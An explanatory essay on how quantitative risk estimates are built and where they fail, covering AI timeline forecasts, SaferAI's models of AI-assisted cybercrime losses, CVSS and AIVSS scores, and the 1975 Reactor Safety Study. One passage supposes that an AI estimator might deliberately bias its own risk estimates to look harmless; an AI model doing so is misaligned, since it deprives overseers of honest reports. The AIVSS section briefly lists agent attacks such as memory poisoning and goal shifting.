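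The other test is whether a different result would have changed a decision. The team's beliefs did respond to its models. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that his intuition favoured earlier dates, but that he was mostly going with the model's result. The scenario's date, however, stayed at 2027 when the corrected median moved to late 2029. The model was a genuine attempt to work out a date, so it wasn't theater in the full sense. The graph came much closer to theater, since people used it to judge a forecast that it didn't show.

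### The forecast in late 2026

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February 2026 that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of their scenario's pace. By August they estimated the pace at 70% to 90%. Some predictions had failed. For example, China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and a survey showed no rise in public attention to AI.

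Part of titotal's case has since weakened. One of the six curves in the critique levelled off at a horizon of 10 hours, which is hard to reconcile with Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Its author thinks that time horizons at a 50% success rate are already growing superexponentially on software tasks that are easy to check. This supports the AI 2027 authors' view of the curve's general shape, at least for those tasks, but not their original figure of 10%.

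In November the forecast moved again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from these figures that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. This is a harder milestone than the automated coder, because a company that reached it would no longer need human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

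The new date depends heavily on METR's estimate, but METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At 1.3, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, instead of the 1.7 used for the new date. If the superhuman researcher does arrive in 2027, the scenario's timing will have been close to right, but the 2025 model would deserve little of the credit, because its corrected median was November 2029.

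## SaferAI's models of losses from AI-assisted cybercrime

SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing the risks of AI, has modelled how much more damage cybercriminals would do with help from AI, starting from what tests of AI can already measure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) presents nine of these models. They are the most detailed attempt so far to turn AI test scores into expected losses, and their totals rest on thousands of smaller estimates.

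### From a test score to an annual loss

Each model covers one scenario, which specifies the attacker, the target and the general type of attack. The scenarios range from amateur fraud against small firms to espionage by a leading state. For each one the researchers first estimated a baseline, the yearly loss if attackers got no real help from AI. They used police, industry and press data, often two or three years old, and had an expert review the result. The loss is a product of four factors:

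attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose ten groups each make 200 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $300,000 of damage per success. The yearly loss is $30 million. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the loss would rise about fivefold, to $152 million. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of several steps, each conditional on the one before, as in Carlsmith's estimate.

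To model the effect of AI, the researchers used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which are standard sets of security tasks for AI systems. They ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and asked what value a factor would take if attackers had an AI that could do a given task and every easier one. The answers give the uplift, which is the increase in an attacker's success, reach or harm from using AI.

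AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so someone has to decide which task represents a given score. The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which the researchers, with the help of AI, had ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the system as able to do the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three harder tasks.

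The human experts had considered only five tasks from each benchmark, so the researchers had to pick the hardest of those five that was supposedly within the system's reach. The report's text ranks the task they picked 13th, but a table in the same report ranks it 16th. If the table is right, they should have picked the task ranked third under their rule. On Cybench, the model based on human estimates represents the same AI with a task that took the fastest human team 11 minutes, while the other models use a 43-minute task.

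The researchers then fitted a curve to each estimate, turning a best guess and a range into a probability distribution. In each run of a Monte Carlo simulation, they picked one expert at random and multiplied values drawn from that expert's curves. Together, the runs produced a distribution of annual losses. Taking all the factors in a run from one expert avoids a weakness of *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which mixed one person's optimistic estimates with another's pessimistic ones.

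### Nine experts and five simulated ones

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on a single scenario, in which a criminal group of about ten people holds a small or medium-sized company to ransom. Each expert considered ten factors at five levels of AI capability. For each of the 50 combinations, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their answers online, with superforecasters moderating, and answered again, a procedure known as a modified Delphi study. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's post about the project, says that one such exercise costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

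For the other eight scenarios, the uplift estimates came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The researchers also gave the language model the ransomware scenario to compare its answers with the human experts'. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. The increase in total risk calculated from the human estimates could be more than ten times the increase calculated from the language model's estimates.

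Errors compound here as they did in Carlsmith's estimate. If two quantities were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 11, even if every probability were right. The close agreement on probabilities is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the totals based on the language model may be systematically too low.

The human answers had faults too. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline for a factor that AI was supposed to increase, and seems to have overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI. During the discussion, many experts said it was hard to infer from coding and security tasks whether an AI would help criminals get victims to pay.

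### Two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce losses

With the best AI of late 2025, the models' expected losses are higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. They fall in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's written reasons suggest that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. That is conceivable, but such attackers could stop using a tool that didn't help.

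Murray and colleagues trace the falls partly to the way the language model answered. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a small chance of a very high value, while the language model tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ones. For quantities, the mean of the fitted curve is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6,

where the lowest and highest values are the ends of the curve. Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a best guess of 20 and runs from 10 to 200. Its mean is 48. If the language model thinks AI will raise the best guess to 22 but gives a range of 15 to 35, the new mean is 23. The model would then report that AI had cut this factor by more than half, when the estimator had said that it would go up.

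In the estimates based on human experts, the mean lies above the middle half of the distribution, so more than three quarters of the simulated losses are smaller than the mean. Each of the nine experts supplies about a ninth of the draws, so two experts with very high estimates could be enough to produce this. The report's main charts compare means, while SaferAI's post shows medians for the same scenario, so the two give readers different impressions of the losses.

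The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the results may still help with relative questions, such as which risks to tackle first. But the two apparent falls make even that use doubtful for the eight scenarios that rely on the language model, because a ranking is of little use if the method behind it can get the direction of a change wrong.

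### The same questions with other language models

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) put the ransomware questions to two other language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz is also a co-author of the SaferAI report. Each model played five experts. The table shows the median answers after discussion for the most capable level of AI, and the total number of attempts they imply.

| Source of estimate | Attackers | Attempts per attacker per year | Total attempts per year |
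|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | about 8,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | about 158,000 |

AI multiplies the number of attempts by about four according to GPT-5.1, by six according to the human experts, and by almost 80 according to Claude Opus 4.1. SaferAI's finding that language models give lower estimates than people therefore doesn't hold for language models in general. If SaferAI had used Opus 4.1 for the other eight scenarios, its loss estimates might have been far higher.

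Giving a model different roles to play doesn't solve this, because five simulated experts on one model provide much less independent judgment than a panel of five people. In the first round, estimates from two simulated experts running on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same simulated expert running on two language models differed by 4.8. Discussion reduced the first gap to 0.5 points but the second only to 4.4.

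Lorenz and Fritz also found that the question about the size of the ransom was ambiguous. The worksheet said that 30% of victims pay a ransom, which averages $550,000. The question was meant to cover only victims who pay, but a reader could take it to mean the average over all successful attacks, which is $165,000. The human panel used $550,000. On each of the two AI panels, four of the five simulated experts started from $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten started within 6% of $550,000.

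Discussion had made the problem worse on the Opus 4.1 panel. The one simulated expert that had interpreted the question correctly lowered its answer from $575,000 to $275,000 after noting that it was unusually high. Lorenz and Fritz's result shows that a few words in a worksheet can change one factor more than threefold. It doesn't establish why SaferAI's human and simulated experts disagreed, because Lorenz and Fritz used different language models from SaferAI's.

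### Whether numbers reveal disagreement

SaferAI's main defence of publishing such uncertain numbers is that experts can then see exactly where they disagree and improve the estimates together. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, an earlier SaferAI post, applies this argument to AI companies' safety policies, which mostly set limits on what a model can do rather than on the harm it may cause. In its example, two people argue about whether a company's safeguards are good enough. One fears a disaster that kills more than a million people, while the other puts the chance of that at 5% and considers it acceptable. They disagree about how likely the disaster is and how much risk society should accept, and neither disagreement would have been visible if the policy mentioned only capabilities.

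Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) add in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a numerical prediction can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts that damages will rise tenfold and losses barely change in the following years, its builders know they have to review it.

The repeat study supports the defence. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 cited the same limits on the number of attackers, such as law enforcement and a saturated criminal market, about equally often, but one estimate was more than six times the other. Anyone who read only the written reasons would have concluded that the two panels agreed. The ambiguity in the ransom question was also discovered because the figures didn't match.

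SaferAI had said that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* replied that experts who agree on the narrow facts but not on the total must disagree about how the facts combine, and that organisers who choose the formula themselves hide that disagreement. The commenter would rather ask experts directly for the expected damage and have them explain their answers.

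The commenter also listed effects that the formula leaves out. Attacks might multiply once they become very profitable, and companies that lose a lot of money will improve their defences. SaferAI's models keep defences constant and assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. SaferAI agreed that such effects matter, but said that experts asked for a single total might each have a different scenario in mind. It also cited older research in which estimates built from parts were better than direct ones, though it conceded that the finding might not apply to models like its own.

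SaferAI would like to ask for both kinds of estimate and compare them, but hasn't had the time or money. The comparison seems worth making, since a direct question would add little work for experts who already answer 50 each. Without it, experts can show that they disagree about the inputs, but they have no way to record that they reject the formula.

### Correlated factors

In September 2026, some of the SaferAI researchers and others published *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts to describe what such models still lack. One concern is that most current models treat their parameters as independent. An AI that helps with one part of an attack will probably help with others, so errors in the parameters are likely to be correlated, as with Carlsmith's steps. Going from five parameters to ten raises the number of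 pairs that might be correlated from 10 to 45.

A rough calculation shows how much the pairs can matter. Suppose a model multiplies ten factors, each of which could typically be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and suppose that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If they are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of 3.6. If every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the product is typically off by a factor of about 12. The expected loss rises as well, because high values now tend to occur together. It grows by a factor of

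e^(45 × 0.3 × (ln 1.5)²) ≈ 9.

Even a correlation of 0.1 would double it. These figures overstate the effect for a model like SaferAI's, in which several factors are probabilities that cannot exceed 100%. SaferAI also partly addresses the problem by asking for conditional probabilities and drawing all the factors from one expert at a time. But the draws from that expert's curves are still independent, which SaferAI calls "a limiting assumption".

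Measuring the correlations would mean asking experts for more numbers, which they might estimate badly. Jackson and colleagues see this as a reason to use fewer parameters. Workshop participants warned that where data are poor, a more detailed model may give "a false sense of accuracy" while depending heavily on weak assumptions. They also suggested that many current models work as lower bounds, because nobody can model every scenario. Treating SaferAI's totals as lower bounds is risky, since the assumptions of constant defences and unrestricted access raise them.

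### Checking the models against outcomes

Insurers can test a flood model against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues point out that no such records exist for the catastrophes AI risk models are meant to prevent, and that waiting for them to happen would defeat the models' purpose. SaferAI says it hasn't yet compared its cybercrime models with real incidents, although frequent ransomware attacks should make testing easier. Victims often keep attacks quiet, sources give very different figures for the damage, and incident records rarely show whether the attacker used AI. As criminals come to use AI routinely, the baseline without it will also become impossible to observe.

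Agreement with human experts is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, two panels of experts estimated how much AI would help attackers at five levels of capability, and the panels' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points. Lorenz and Fritz found that GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of the higher panel, but this supports the model's accuracy only if that panel was right.

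They also tested language models on questions with known answers. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 predicted AI systems' scores on three security benchmarks with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. But the models had seen the other systems' scores on the same benchmark, and nobody can give an estimator a comparable list of losses from AI-assisted crime. A more relevant check would be an experiment in which some volunteers attempt a task with AI and others without it. Jackson and colleagues suggest using such trials to test individual parts of a risk model.

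The workshop paper also raises the problem of circularity when AI systems estimate the risk from AI. The estimator shares its origins, and perhaps its blind spots, with the systems under assessment, and a more capable estimator might deliberately bias its answers. In SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the uplift estimates and was also the system whose score on one benchmark, Cybench, defined the best AI at the time. Nothing suggests that it tried to look harmless, but the study offers no way to tell whether its caution was honest or self-serving.

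### When the tests run out

SaferAI chose Cybench and BountyBench partly because no AI had yet saturated them by solving practically every task. In late 2025, the best systems solved 55% of the Cybench tasks that their developer had run and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. The highest setting in SaferAI's models represents an AI that can complete every task in both benchmarks. Once real systems reach that level, the estimates can't rise any further, so an AI that only just completes the tasks gets the same expected loss as a far more capable one. Participants at the 2026 workshop raised saturation as a concern.

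The report's "state of the art" setting describes AI as of October 2025, so anyone who quotes its figure in late 2026 is describing much weaker systems. The setting was probably too low even then, because the BountyBench leaderboard did not include the newest models.

SaferAI promised to release all nine models in full. When the commenter doubted that benchmark scores are very informative about Mythos Preview, a more recent AI model, SaferAI accepted that relying on two benchmarks was probably its main limitation. It plans to add more realistic security exercises and records of real incidents, but better evidence will mean more work for the experts. Linking a factor to both benchmarks, at five levels each, would already require 25 estimates instead of five.

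## Decimal severity scores for AI vulnerabilities

SaferAI gave its results in dollars per year, so later losses could in principle prove them wrong. Security teams more often use severity scores, which have no unit. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adjusts a CVSS score for AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) introduced the current version in March. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards.

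### How CVSS reaches a number

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains CVSS. An assessor answers fixed questions about a flaw, such as whether attackers can reach it over a network and how badly it exposes data. Many of the answers are ranks, such as "none", "low" or "high". In version 3.1, a formula turns eight answers into numbers and combines them into a base score. Scores from 4.0 count as medium, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical.

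According to *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022), the maintainers of CVSS sorted some real flaws into five levels of severity, chose a range of scores for each level, and built an equation that put the flaws roughly in the right ranges. The equation did not come from data on attacks. To test it, Mell and colleagues asked 12 experts from the maintainers' group to compare 66 common types of flaw. The equation's scores differed by an average of only 0.13 points from scores that fully agreed with the experts' combined judgment, and never by more than 0.40. The equation therefore closely matches the maintainers' opinion, but the test doesn't show that their opinion matches the harm that flaws cause. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* argues that the scores don't correlate with which flaws attackers exploit.

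AIVSS requires CVSS version 4.0, which relies on ranking more openly than earlier versions do. Its designers grouped 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 sets and used experts' comparisons to order the sets from least to most severe, according to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023). A score of 9.4 therefore reflects a position in this ranking. The guide also warns that the base score measures severity, not risk.

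### From 7.1 to 9.4

OWASP, a community that publishes free guidance on software security, created AIVSS on the premise that a flaw is more dangerous in a system that can act by itself. The assessor starts with the flaw's CVSS score and rates the agent on ten factors, including its autonomy, its tools, its memory and its contact with other agents. Each factor counts as 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if partial and 1 if full. The final score is

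AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat] × mitigation.

The threat value is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working method exists, and 0.5 if nobody knows of one. The mitigation value is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker sends a customer-service agent a message that passes through it and crashes the agents behind it. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.1. OWASP rates six factors as full and four as partial, so they add up to 8. With a known method of attack and no safeguards, the score is

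7.1 + (10 − 7.1) × 0.8 × 0.97 = 9.3504,

which rounds to 9.4 and makes a high-severity flaw critical. If nobody knew how to exploit it, the score would be 8.3.

OWASP recommends 0.97 as the default threat value because many attacks on agents are written in plain language, and AI can quickly turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. These are good reasons for a high value, but they don't justify choosing 0.97 over 0.9. Using 0.9 would lower the score to 9.2.

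### Arithmetic on ranks

The ratings "none", "partial" and "full" put agents in order but don't measure how far apart they are. OWASP rates an agent's autonomy as partial if it acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical work, and as full if it acts alone in live or critical systems. Nobody has measured whether partial autonomy is half as dangerous as full autonomy. A quarter would be just as defensible, since sandboxes are meant to contain damage.

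Changing the value of "partial" from 0.5 to 0.25 reverses the order of two of OWASP's examples, the crashing agents and a case in which a criminal uses an AI agent and a deepfaked identity to extort a chief executive. The extortion case has a CVSS score of 7.4, seven full factors and one partial factor. With OWASP's values it scores 9.3, just below the crashing agents' 9.4. With "partial" at 0.25, it scores 9.2 and the crashing agents score 9.1. The order reverses at any value below about 0.43.

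The table shows five of the examples under three values for "partial".

| Example | CVSS | Partial = 0.25 | Partial = 0.5 (OWASP) | Partial = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashing agents | 7.1 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| Deepfake extortion | 7.4 | 9.2 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| False data shuts off a city's water | 6.9 | 8.9 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| Employee poisons an agent's memory | 5.8 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| Attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goals | 2.1 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.3 |

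OWASP tells users not to average AIVSS scores and to treat scores in the same severity band as equal, so the reversal shouldn't affect anyone's priorities. But it also says that differences across a band boundary are meaningful, and the value given to partial factors can change which band a score falls in. At 0.25, the attack on the water supply drops from critical to high and the shifting goals from high to medium. At 0.75, the poisoned memory becomes critical. It would also become critical at 0.5 if an assessor raised one of its partial factors to full.

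The formula also subtracts the CVSS score from 10, which treats a ranking of severity as a measurement of distance. As a result, a ten-factor total of 6.5 adds 5.0 points to a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 but only 0.4 to one with a score of 9.3. This clusters scores near the top of the scale. CVSS spreads OWASP's ten examples across all four bands from low to critical, while AIVSS rates seven as critical and three as high.

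Safeguards lower the score because the mitigation value multiplies the whole of it. A flaw with strong safeguards can score at most 6.7, which is medium, and one with even partial safeguards cannot be critical. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier for strong safeguards provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work.

The worked scores don't closely match the opinions of OWASP's contributors either. In a December 2025 survey, contributors ranked unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals just behind the most severe risk, violations of access control. The worked examples for those two categories rank seventh and last by score. Each example covers only one scenario, so this comparison isn't a fair test of the formula, but the survey doesn't support the decimal scores.

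### How far assessors disagree

In a 2018 paper, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University argued that too many organisations used CVSS base scores to decide how much risk a flaw posed to them, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*. They also wrote that the CVSS formula had no empirical or theoretical justification. In later work they objected that CVSS ignores danger to human life, for example from flaws in medical devices. Art Manion, one of the critics, had contributed to CVSS himself, as he noted in *Desperately Seeking Severity* (Manion, 2017). Jonathan Spring, who led the 2018 paper, later helped Mell and colleagues test the formula.

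Even a perfect formula would give consistent scores only if assessors entered the same answers for the same flaw. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who used CVSS at work to rate four flaws each. One was a flaw in the Chrome browser that a victim could trigger by downloading a malicious file. About 70% said the attack came over the network, which is the official answer, and 30% said it was local. For a similar flaw in Adobe Acrobat, the official answer is "local", and about 40% got it wrong. If such a flaw gives an attacker full control and needs one action from the victim, changing this answer from "local" to "network" raises the CVSS version 3.1 score from 7.8 to 8.8.

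Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings. Wunder and colleagues found that wrong answers had more to do with the questions than with the assessors or their experience, although 30% of the assessors had never read the documentation. They chose questions that experts found difficult, so disagreement over a typical flaw may be smaller. Version 4.0 has also dropped one of the three questions they studied. But an earlier study that chose most of its flaws at random found that 38% of assessments differed in severity from the US government's vulnerability database.

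AIVSS adds ten judgments to those CVSS already requires, and several are hard to make from outside. For example, an assessor has to decide whether an agent's guardrails are "strict" or "weak".

### When a risk matrix does worse than chance

Organisations also combine ranks in a risk matrix, a grid with frequency on one axis and severity on the other. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts both scores and matrices as risk estimates. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can rank risks worse than chance when more frequent harms tend to be less severe.

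Suppose a matrix counts a yearly probability below 50% and a loss below $50 million each as low. It rates a risk low if both are low, medium if one is high, and high if both are high.

| Yearly chance | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $35 million | Low | $14 million |
| 70% | $5 million | Medium | $3.5 million |
| 5% | $70 million | Medium | $3.5 million |

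The risk with the lowest rating has four times the expected loss of the others. In each row, the percentage and the loss in millions add up to 75. In any set of risks with this pattern, every "medium" risk has an expected loss of at most $12.5 million, and every "low" one has more. Using the matrix to decide which of a low and a medium risk is worse would therefore always give the wrong answer, whereas tossing a coin would give the right one half the time.

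The matrix would do much better if the frequent harms were also the larger ones. In computer crime the opposite is plausible, because small frauds happen every day and attacks that disable a city are rare.

### Sorting thousands of flaws

One argument for a rough score is that no team can estimate the expected loss from every new software flaw, whereas a CVSS assessment takes about five minutes. The number of newly published flaws rose from 18,325 in 2020 to 29,065 in 2023, and the typical organisation can fix only about 15% of them, according to Wixey's *Prioritizing patching*. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 85% of assessors thought CVSS was inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

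A common scale also lets a software maker and its customers discuss a flaw without each having to devise their own way of rating it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* lists, as one of the system's benefits, a standard method that works for any vendor or platform. For this purpose, consistency can matter more than accuracy, since the order of repairs stays the same even if every score is a point too high.

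This defence works when a team is sorting similar flaws and can easily correct a mistake, for instance by fixing a flaw a month later than it should have. Assessors must also be consistent, at least about large differences. CVSS can probably separate a flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over a server from one that reveals the server's version number, but it is much less reliable for choosing between an 8.8 and a 7.8. A team that can fix only 15% of its flaws may have to make many such choices, and AIVSS could make them harder if it rates most flaws as critical.

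The defence fails when someone uses the score to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Payment card rules adopted in 2007 required merchants to have no flaw with a CVSS score of 4.0 or more, so a flaw at 3.9 could stay. A fixed limit is easy to audit, but a disputed answer to one scoring question can move a flaw across it.

AIVSS goes further and confuses severity with risk in the formula itself. OWASP calls the CVSS score a "baseline risk floor" and the amount added to it the "Agentic AI Risk Score", but the formula has no input for how often attackers will try or how much money a victim will lose. OWASP suggests that a committee use the scores and its own judgment to classify each AI system as high, moderate or low risk before release. The classification then determines how much testing the system gets. Using a score to assign extra testing is reasonable, since a mistake mostly wastes time.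 Approving a release because the score is 6.9 instead of 7.1 would be unreasonable, because changing the value assigned to "partial" can produce that difference.

OWASP is also working on a version of a decision-tree method that Spring and others developed as an alternative to CVSS. Teams using the method answer questions about their own situation to decide what to do. For teams that want to keep the existing severity bands, *CVSS v4*, from CERT/CC, a security group at Carnegie Mellon, converts the version 4.0 answers directly into "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" without a number.

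## The Reactor Safety Study and why scrutinized institutions turn to numbers

In the 1970s, US officials used a risk estimate to argue that the public should accept nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of power reactors. It broke accidents into component events, assigned each event a probability and combined the probabilities. Engineers still use these methods, but the commission stopped supporting the headline number a little over three years later.

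### An agency that needed an answer

The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had wanted such a number since the 1950s. In 1957 it published an estimate that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the Commission polled experts and suggested the chance was around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) reports that some experts refused to give any probability because that would imply one could be calculated.

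In 1964 Congress asked for an update. Reactors had grown, so the estimated worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths. To put this in context, the agency again looked for probabilities. A contractor used limited operating data to estimate one major accident in 500 years of operation, which would mean two a year in a country with 1,000 reactors. Another estimate, which combined judgment with failure data, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The two estimates differed by a factor of at least 200,000, and the agency did not release the update.

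Reactor makers' estimates were no better. General Electric put the odds that a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency at less than one in 400 trillion, while other experts put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the agency, complained to his superiors of "fake probabilities".

By 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission could no longer rely on its own assurances about reactor safety. A senator had demanded the unpublished update, a federal court had ordered the commission to consider a wider range of hazards, and the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know why the commission dismissed the worst accidents as too unlikely to analyse. The commission hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so that an outsider would lead a new study. He warned at the start that the result would have "a significant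 lack of precision".

The people behind the study wanted different things from it. Saul Levine, who ran it day to day, thought risk assessment could settle technical disputes. The agency's general manager hoped to "bury" the 1957 figures. James Ramey, a commissioner and a passionate supporter of nuclear power, did not want Rasmussen to estimate deaths before showing convincingly how unlikely accidents were. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," Ramey said. He also added a section comparing reactors with everyday dangers, which became the executive summary.

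### From pumps and pipes to one in 20,000

No US commercial reactor had melted down, so Rasmussen's team could not estimate the probability of a meltdown by counting past ones. They combined two kinds of diagram instead. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safety system and traces back through the faults that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of the faults when several parts must all fail, and adds them when any one failure is enough. Adding is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.

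Take an invented example. Emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if its power supply does. Each pump fails one time in 100, and the power supply one time in 1,000. If the pumps fail independently, the fault tree gives

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011.

If a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, the event tree then gives about one melt in 900,000 reactor-years.

Now suppose that a tenth of pump failures come from a maintenance mistake that disables both pumps at once. The chance of losing both rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 900, and melts become almost twice as frequent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and data on single pumps don't show it. The shared causes in Carlsmith's six steps create the same problem.

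The team did this for thousands of accident paths, using data on pumps, valves and human error. To estimate deaths, they combined possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census figures, producing 140,000 combinations. To their surprise, the chance of a meltdown came out 50 times higher than the one in a million that regulators had long assumed, although they also found that a typical melt would probably kill nobody. The agency had paid for the analysis hoping for reassurance, and the result contradicted what it believed, which is a good sign that the analysis itself was not theater.

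### Reactors and meteorites

Most policymakers and members of the public read only the 12-page executive summary, which opened with comparisons. Some of its figures appear below. The reactor figures cover 100 plants.

| Event in the US | Killing 100 or more | Killing 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Plane crash | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Fire | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 200 years |
| Earthquake | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 50 years |
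| Meteorite | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
| Reactor accident | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |

The Reactor Safety Study estimated that someone living near a reactor had one chance in 5 billion per year of dying in a reactor accident, compared with one in 4,000 for a car accident. Unlike the car figure, which came from counting actual deaths, the reactor figure came from a model that no accident had tested. The study did give error ranges, a factor of five either way for probabilities and a factor of four for deaths, but put them in notes under the graphs.

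The graphs also left out what were probably most of the deaths. They covered only people who would die soon after an accident, because the study had no comparable long-term data for fires or plane crashes. Its later pages estimate that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would kill fewer than ten people quickly but cause about 170 extra cancers a year. If that rate lasted for 30 years, the total would be about 5,000.

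### The Lewis review

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which published the final study. In 1977 Representative Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. The regulator appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study, under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues could not tell whether the study's estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had "greatly understated" its error bounds (*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 1978).

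The reviewers found some faults that would make the risk estimate too low and others that would make it too high. Rasmussen's team had dealt inadequately with common-cause failures, and the reviewers doubted its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. But the team had also given operators no credit for improvising, which the staff of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done during a fire in 1975. Nobody could say how far these faults cancelled out.

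The estimate went well beyond operating experience. Large commercial reactors had by then run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown. If the true rate had been one in 100 per year, there would still have been a 5% chance of such a clean record. Experience could therefore rule out rates above about one in 100, but the much lower estimate of one in 20,000 depended on the trees. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a rate far below the limit set by experience.

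The reviewers accepted that judgment can produce good probabilities. They noted that the final odds at a racetrack are subjective, yet match the results remarkably well over time. But bettors can learn from thousands of races, while nobody had seen a power reactor melt. The reviewers also found the study "inscrutable" because a reader could hardly follow one calculation from beginning to end. They called the executive summary a poor description of the study's contents, and Lewis told the regulator that the summary's purpose was to assure the public that reactors were safe.

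The regulator's chairman sent its response to Congress on 18 January 1979 (Hendrie, 1979). The regulator withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the study's summary and no longer considered its estimate of overall risk reliable, but still supported wider use of the method. Staff could use the method to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for a decision. They also had to send the review to everyone known to have received the study and enclose it with every future copy.

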